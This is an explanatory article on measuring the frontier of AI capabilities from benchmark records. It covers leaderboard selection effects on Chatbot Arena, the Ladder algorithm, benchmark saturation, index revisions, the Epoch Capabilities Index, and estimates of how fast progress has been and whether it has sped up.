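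Under the running-maximum rule, a small open-weight model named Solar Mini led the open models in early 2024. Bulatov excluded it because the index ranked it above open models of the time that he considered stronger, including Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B. The benchmarks probably caused this ranking. Bulatov used a 2026 version of the index for every model, and its tests are so hard that models from 2023 score close to the bottom, where small differences in score mean little.

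The removal is reasonable, and Bulatov explains it on the page. But it relies on his judgment of which models were really stronger, which is what the index is supposed to measure. Checking records by hand also tends to catch only the surprising ones, so a lucky score from a well-known developer would look normal and stay on the line. A rule fixed in advance, such as starting the line only above a minimum score, would treat all developers alike.

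### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A single developer can also create extra chances at a record by testing many variants of a model in private and publishing the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this was happening on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

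"The Leaderboard Illusion" used head-to-head comparisons collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 to identify models being tested under codenames. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Meta's total was 43 when variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding were included. Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests, so the public could see the best variant's score without knowing how many others had scored lower.

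To see how much luck could raise a model's rating, Cohere secretly entered two identical copies of one of its models. They got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A developer who kept only the higher rating would have gained 17 points over the lower one without changing the model. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

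LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the best of several noisy results tends to produce a higher score.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

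If the variants are equally good, a rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, and the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high. Cohere's test had wider margins of error, at which the best of 27 identical variants would gain around 20 points. On the chess rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

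Larger gains require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. In that case, the winning variant's score may be mostly deserved, and LMArena regards finding the best variant as a legitimate use of the site. The comparison can still be unfair to a developer who entered only one variant. LMArena said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs in their data and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

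Private testing also gives developers data on what Arena's visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On questions taken from Arena, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons against a Llama model, and the copy trained with the most won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were nearly the same, at 66.5% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of Arena's voters. The result still suggests that training on what a leaderboard's users ask and prefer can raise a model's rank, and new votes from the same users would not correct this.

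### Arena's later rules

In the best-known case, which involved more than luck, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Without that correction, a chart of open-weight models could have shown the open frontier at a score from a model that nobody could download.

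Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that May, LMArena would mark a score as provisional if more than ten variants had been in testing at once, and keep the mark until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. In September, the site extended the label to every model first tested anonymously and changed it to "preliminary", according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. By April 2026, developers who wanted a score before general release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

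New votes are good for correcting lucky ratings because people cast them after the developer has picked the winning variant. Adding them to the old votes reduces the effect of luck, which can be removed entirely by discarding the old votes. Arena sometimes discards them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four of its leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from that month onwards. Arena also now shows, next to each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that are possible within the margins of error.

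Arena has not adopted the strongest recommendations from Singh and colleagues, who proposed publishing every private result permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, still lets developers test multiple variants and shares the results privately, so readers can't tell whether a leading model was a developer's only attempt or its thirtieth. A frontier built from Arena ratings may need revision if it includes models still labeled preliminary.

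### The Ladder

Another remedy is to ignore improvements too small to be convincing. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm that does this for machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions repeatedly, see their score each time, and can adjust the next attempt to suit the test data.

The simplest version works as follows, with higher scores counting as better:

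1. Choose a margin, say two points, and keep track of the best published score.
2. When a submission arrives, score it on the hidden test data.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again and reveal nothing else.

If the best reported score is 70, the leaderboard returns 70 for a submission that earns 71.5. It returns 72 for one that earns 72.6, and the next submission will then need more than 74 to raise the best score.

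The last step limits what teams can learn from repeated attempts. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the combination scores well. In their experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted towards the leaderboard. The attack strongly inflated the score on a Kaggle-style leaderboard, but its other 8,000 answers were no better than coin flips. Under the Ladder, the inflation was small because the attacker learns something from a random submission only when it beats the best score so far, which soon becomes rare.

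Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n test questions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability and a suitable margin. An attack on the Kaggle-style leaderboard can cause an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of attempts. But the Ladder's guarantee is weak for benchmarks of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the bound is about 16 percentage points before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

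A second version sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best submission, question by question, and requires a lead of more than one standard error of the difference. If two models disagree on 30 of 200 questions, the newer one must get at least six more right. Models that mostly agree need a smaller lead. The test is still lenient, because Blum and Hardt put it at roughly the 15% significance level. It would let through about one in seven equally good challengers even if each had only one try.

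They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the automatic version of the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. This mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to correct, as was the case in that competition.

Requiring a minimum margin for new records would prevent some false steps in the line, but it would also delay the recording of some small, real gains. If a model had to beat a best score of 70 by more than two points, models with true scores of 70.5, 71, 71.5 and 72 would all leave the line flat. A model at 72.5 would then get credit for the whole advance, although it improved on its predecessor by only half a point. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median rise in 2025 was 0.8 points, even a one-point margin would have delayed or merged many of the records.

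A margin doesn't remove the winner's curse either. A model that gains five points by luck easily clears a two-point margin, and the next model must then beat the inflated score by two more points. The Ladder also depends on limiting what each developer learns from the test. Developers who have the questions can test their models privately as often as they like. A team with several accounts, each with its own Ladder, can combine what it learns from them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A single Ladder for all entrants avoids this problem and suits a frontier chart, which needs only one best score.

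## Keeping scores comparable when benchmarks fill up

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so a frontier drawn from a single benchmark must eventually flatten, even if models keep improving. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation usually takes one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A chart that covers a longer period has to combine several benchmarks, and the method used can change the shape of the line and which models set records.

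### Why the line flattens

A model that scores 96% on a 200-question test has missed only eight questions, so even a far better model can beat it by at most four points. A slightly better model may not beat it at all, because luck on a few questions can outweigh the difference between them.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100% if some of the questions are faulty. Epoch AI notes that the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% across its first three tiers. A model that got credit for every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 57%, so top scores would have levelled off there even though the benchmark seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

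A benchmark also loses precision before models reach its maximum score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the loss with a simple model fitted to Epoch AI's data. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of about four points. The four-point figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes errors are equally large at every score, but real scores vary less near the maximum.

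A benchmark's top score may stop rising because the benchmark is saturated, because the technology has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, which studied 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision using data from Papers with Code.

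Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. They found that 460 rose fairly steadily and 378 rose quickly and then levelled off. The other 241 stayed nearly flat before jumping sharply, so it would have been wrong to declare any of them finished during the flat stretch.

Ott and colleagues also followed the benchmarks from year to year. In language processing, researchers created new ones much faster from 2015 to 2018, and from 2019 many existing ones had no new records or no results at all. Nobody had worked out the highest achievable score for most benchmarks, so they measured each improvement as a share of the distance between the first result and the best one. This makes different benchmarks comparable, but every curve ends at 100%, whether the benchmark is full or researchers have abandoned it.

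Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from the Intelligence Index in September 2026, calling the benchmark exceptional but saturated. Models were still improving, since OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored four points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the revised index.

Some benchmarks are already partly full at launch. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts at launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore scores models only on the other 40, where GPT-6 Astra got 72%. A model that got 72% on those 40 and solved all 30 easier questions would score 84% on the full set. Dropping the easier questions leaves more room for scores to rise, even though the models haven't changed.

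### What new tests do to an index

An index that averages benchmark scores will flatten too unless its maintainers replace the saturated tests, but after each replacement, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, according to datamager, a blogger who recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive.

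Artificial Analysis's published version history confirms that the two scores came from different sets of tests. The firm used version 2.2 of the index for most of August 2025 and version 4.1 a year later. In between, it removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 and IFBench, and added tests of command-line work, customer service, office work, factual recall and research physics. The top score also fell at other version changes, to 51 under version 4.0, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports, and to 58 under version 5.0.

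| Date | Index version | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 69 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 51 |
| August 2026 | 4.1 | 61 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 |

For example, a model that scores 95, 90, 60 and 55 on an index's four equally weighted tests averages 75. If the maintainers replace the first test with one on which the model scores 15, its average drops to 55.

New tests also change the gaps between models. When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from three points to 12. (Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released the weights.) The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at different effort settings grew from 10 points to 20. Adding a fixed number of points to the old scores does not make them comparable with the new ones, because a point on one version is not worth the same as a point on the other.

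Rerunning every old model on the new tests is expensive, and some closed models are no longer available. Old models would also get similarly low scores on hard new tests, which is how Solar Mini came to lead the open models of early 2024.

Delaying updates also has drawbacks. Artificial Analysis held back updates to keep its index stable through a run of major launches, then decided in September 2026 that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. It released versions 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 in less than two months.

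Maintainers also replace benchmarks for reasons other than saturation. datamager forecast that SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and τ³-Banking, a customer service test, would remain useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis had dropped both by the end of October 2026, as it moved towards private tests and more realistic work. Changing what an index measures creates a break in its scores, even if none of its tests have filled up.

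### The model behind the ECI

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, has new questions every year, but its scores stay comparable. Examiners use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. If everyone's marks fall because a test is harder, the method gives a higher estimate of the test's difficulty instead of a lower estimate of the students' ability.

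Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to AI models, and Epoch AI built the ECI on their work. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, more capable models should score as follows:

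| Capability above difficulty | Expected score | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

A one-unit gain in capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but the same gain raises a score of 95.3% only to 98.2%. On a 200-question test, if the two models' errors were independent, the first difference would be nearly five standard errors and the second less than two. Even if models improved at a steady pace, the frontier of scores would therefore flatten, and the later gains would be hard to distinguish from chance.

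Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but models also approach its maximum score sooner. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, according to Epoch AI. On these curves, a model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI.

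### Linking models that took different tests

Two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other results connect them. Suppose model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A is then one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scores 73%. B is therefore one unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and two units above A. The formula also predicts that B would score 95.3% on the old benchmark.

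Real results never fit together this neatly, so the statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works only if the results form a connected network. If one group of models had been tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the data would not show how far apart the groups were.

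*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI includes old tests such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU so that the index reaches further back in time. These saturated benchmarks can't separate today's leading models, but they help connect older models to the rest.

Before fitting its statistical model, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 25%, so that score becomes zero. The adjustment for errors can be large. On the first version of FrontierMath, a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%, which moves the AI model's estimated ability from below the benchmark's difficulty to well above it.

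The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so no finite capability corresponds to a perfect score. Epoch AI therefore counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to about 44. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. A model's other scores limit the effect, but it grows as more benchmarks fill up.

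The ECI switched to a Bayesian method in 2026. In the original paper, an error bar showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, which is hard to interpret as a probability. The newer method produces a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

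### Fixing the scale

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. So someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did using the freezing and boiling points of water.

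Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. The ECI instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, these models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so a difference of 0.84 became 20 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, converts to

130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 146.7.

This is very close to its score of 146.76 in the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

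An ECI score means nothing by itself, and the scale has no maximum. The two anchors have no uncertainty, so every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI may change the anchors in future, which would change every score but not the order of the models.

### What the scale assumes

The ECI treats capability as a single quantity, an assumption that Ho and colleagues made for simplicity and accept is false. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A model built for one kind of work can therefore get a low ECI score even if it is the best at that work.

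Using a single capability number for each AI model, the statistical model's predictions explained about 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The estimated capabilities also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This was useful evidence that the scale measured something beyond its own inputs. The same check would be partly circular today, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks used to calculate the index.

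The model also holds each benchmark's difficulty constant across AI models and dates. If the questions leak into training data, the benchmark becomes easier for later models, and the fit overestimates their capability. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, and Ho and colleagues think this makes its estimated difficulty somewhat too high.

Such errors can distort the distances between models while barely changing their order. Zhu (2026) built a similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* to track the price of AI services at constant quality. Removing benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost the same, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the main estimate of a 0.73-point annual fall. This suggests that on a frontier chart, the order of clearly separated models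 is more reliable than the height of each step.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that the intervals on the ECI depend on modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The formula makes this true for expected scores on benchmarks of matching difficulty, but not necessarily for anything else people care about.

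### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own long-run scale, the Progress Index v1, alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index also uses item response theory, which Artificial Analysis says allows comparisons between models released years apart. The firm now uses the Intelligence Index to measure how well models do on its current tests and the Progress Index to track how much models have improved over time.

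The Progress Index on Artificial Analysis's trends page draws on the firm's own evaluations. Adding a harder test should no longer make the frontier appear to fall, because the index's statistical fit can account for the test's difficulty.

The firm's data is more uniform than the ECI's, which comes from several sources, but the ECI covers a wider range of benchmarks. The firm's own tests have also changed over time. In August 2026 it replaced the AI models that grade three of them, and a stricter or more lenient grader can change scores just as a harder or easier question can.

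### When a refit changes the past

Refitting the ECI had already changed old scores before the revision that cost Gemini 3.1 Pro its record. This table compares the edition published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose newest model came out in December 2025, with the May 2026 edition from Epoch AI:

| Model | Earlier edition | May 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
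| GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 150.94 |

GPT-5 stays at 150 because it is an anchor. Gemini 3 Flash lost nearly two points in the revision and went from 0.85 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 2.78 behind. In the earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro kept its lead when GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. In the later edition, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, both released that day, scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro took the record.

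These revisions are small compared with the published uncertainty. The earlier edition gave Gemini 3 Flash an interval from 149.75 to 156.61, which includes its later score. A frontier line doesn't show this uncertainty, so a revision within those intervals can look like a change to the historical record.

Older parts of the line can move further. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored about 126 in both editions, but Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, now shows it at 122. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, the gap between them has grown from 24 points to 28. The switch to the Bayesian method may explain part of this change. A rate of progress calculated from the chart would differ before and after the change.

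### Frozen or refitted scores

The alternative is to freeze each score once it is published and fit new models and tests around it. datamager built an index this way from Artificial Analysis's data, setting o1 at 1200. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900. Adding new benchmarks didn't change the old scores, but the rule guarantees that, so it isn't evidence that the scores were right. When datamager measured the same models again with a new set of tests, the scores stayed within about 1%, which is more reassuring.

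Freezing scores also carries their errors forward. If a model's frozen score is two points too high and the maintainers calibrate a new benchmark using only that model, they will set the benchmark's difficulty two points too high. Every later model placed on the scale through that benchmark will then also score two points too high. Calibrating with many models averages out some of these errors, but not those the models share.

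The reference models must also remain available so that new tests can be run on them. Developers can withdraw or alter closed models, so open-weight models make safer anchors. Artificial Analysis now uses one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to anchor GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

An index can freeze just some of its component scores. When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the Elo-style AA-Briefcase rating used in the model's Intelligence Index total, so the total doesn't change whenever a new competitor arrives. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published AA-Briefcase rating can still change, so the component scores may no longer add up to the official total.

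Refitted scores are better for studying how models improved because they use everything now known. A frozen series would have greatly overstated the difficulty of the first version of FrontierMath even after the errors came to light. Frozen scores are better for checking what people knew at the time, or for a contract or regulation that depends on a fixed number. Maintainers can serve both purposes by refitting the scores and archiving every edition with its date.

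Forecasts of an index score need to specify which version of the index counts. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method or rescaled the index. If the meaning of the scores changes, whoever settles the market may adjust them to keep them comparable. Traders are therefore betting on how Epoch AI will measure the models as well as on how good the models will be.

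## Reading the pace of progress from a frontier

Analysts estimate the rate of progress from a frontier by fitting a trend line and taking its slope. The slope depends on which points they fit, when the data starts and what the vertical axis measures, so one leaderboard can yield different rates.

### Three slopes from one leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard adds five new models every quarter. The table shows the two best new scores in each quarter, along with the frontier.

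| Quarter | Best new score | Second-best new score | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| 2 | 62 | 48 | 62 |
| 3 | 56 | 52 | 62 |
| 4 | 59 | 56 | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 62 |
| 6 | 70 | 64 | 70 |

The usual method fits a straight line to the records alone. Here the records are 50, 62 and 70, which gives a least-squares slope of 3.4 points a quarter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this method as the default in earlier analyses by Epoch AI and METR.

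An analyst can instead fit a line to the frontier's value at regular intervals, usually every day. With one value per quarter, the slope drops to 2.9 points because the fit now includes the quarters when the frontier stayed at 62.

Analysts can also ignore records and fit a trend line to a high percentile of each period's new models. The upper quartile of five scores is the second-highest, which rises by exactly 4 points a quarter in this example. A single lucky score barely affects this slope, but many new small, cheap models would lower it even if the best models kept improving.

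The estimates differ more when the data ends on a flat stretch. At the end of quarter 5, there would be only two records, one quarter apart. Fitting them would give a slope of 12 points a quarter, but that leaves out the three quarters since the last record. Fitting the quarterly frontier values would give 2.4 points a quarter, and the upper quartile would still give 4.

Daily values can also make the data look more informative than they are. Seventeen records over four years produce more than 1,400 daily values but no new measurements, so a standard error calculated as if the days were independent will be far too small.

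### Why a flat stretch is weak evidence of a plateau

Between quarters 2 and 5 of the invented series, the frontier doesn't move, but the second-best new score rises from 48 to 60. Other models are catching up with one unusually strong model, and a chart of the frontier alone wouldn't show this.

Something similar happened on the ECI in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 had lost its record in an earlier revision but regained it in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September, scoring 162.48 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. No later model in that data beat it, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point. By that date, the frontier had been flat for 84 days.

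The previous 12 waits between records had averaged 53 days. If records arrive at random at that average rate, the chance that a given wait lasts longer than 84 days is

e^(−84/53) ≈ 0.20,

so about one wait in five should be that long. Two of the 12 had already been longer, at 96 and 104 days. The flat stretch was therefore unremarkable, and by mid-November Epoch AI had given Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

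A frontier can start rising again after a long flat stretch. GPT-4 led for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points in the September data, and the frontier then rose another 16 points before the end of that year. A flat stretch is stronger evidence of a slowdown if the models just below the frontier have also stopped improving and the benchmark still has room for higher scores.

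### The 2024 acceleration in the ECI

The best-known claim about pace drawn from a frontier is that progress on the ECI nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, which set 17 records. It fitted two straight lines joined at a break, testing 5,000 dates for the break and keeping the one with the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
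|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the models using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The first favoured the two-slope model by about 13 to 1, and the second, which is stricter, favoured it by about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-slope model scored better in 90% of the samples on the first criterion and about 80% on the second.

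METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, seem consistent with this. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024. But this evidence is only partly independent, because the two datasets include many of the same models and both lean towards work that a computer can check.

The slower of the two ECI slopes, the one before the break, is based on only six of the 17 records. Four of those six came within about three months in 2021 and 2022. The first, DeepMind's Gopher, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but doing so leaves only two records before the break, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

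One record near the break has since disappeared. The original data gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.32 and dated it to May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May 2024 version scores 127.17 and a September 2024 version scores 132.69, but neither sets a record.

The timing of the break also fits poorly with the most popular explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after the interval for the break ends. The method may be partly responsible for this mismatch, because two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump. If a new kind of model causes one, the fit may start the steeper line too early.

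Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, removed this restriction. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It also checked that its broad conclusions held for record scores, daily values and a list of the main developers' named releases.

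Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit the data best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setup developers have not recently trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have been hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be confined to areas such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning (training by trial and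 error) works well.

Any claim of acceleration also assumes that each ECI point represents the same amount of improvement, an assumption Lewis (2026) disputes in *General capability*. Stretching the top of the ECI scale would make the recent slope steeper without changing any model's rank. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* accepts that the slope has no absolute meaning but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, which is reasonable if "progress" means progress on this index.

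### What later data shows

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A straight line fits the reasoning models' record scores well, so the faster pace had lasted for nearly two years.

The figure of 6 points doesn't show that progress among models without reasoning also sped up. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and by 11 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models therefore can't account for the whole acceleration.

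Progress may have accelerated again since then. Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of about 168 for a record in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that range. Measured from record to record, the frontier rose by about 13 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro, and by about 22 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2. The second figure probably overstates the underlying trend because it ends on an unusually large step. It also mixes two editions of the index.

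METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, partly from an internal version of the ECI, that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the comparison period as the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz says it began in March 2024. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

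### METR's doubling time

METR expresses the pace of progress as a doubling time. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. If the factor is 10, the doubling time is

12 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 3.6 months.

Kinniment and colleagues reported this rate in November 2026. By then, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

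METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was about seven months. The two figures cover different periods and different tasks, and both matter a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update, gives these doubling times:

| Start of the data | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

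The 2019 figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for the earliest models. For the trend starting in 2023, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, mainly because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The lists of models also differed slightly. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

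The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January figures of 131 and 89, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January. The choice of rate still matters for forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth would lead to about 190 hours at the 131-day rate and about 470 hours at the 89-day rate.

The long tasks that determine the latest horizons have the least certain lengths. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were too long, the newest models' horizons would be too long, and the trend would look too steep.

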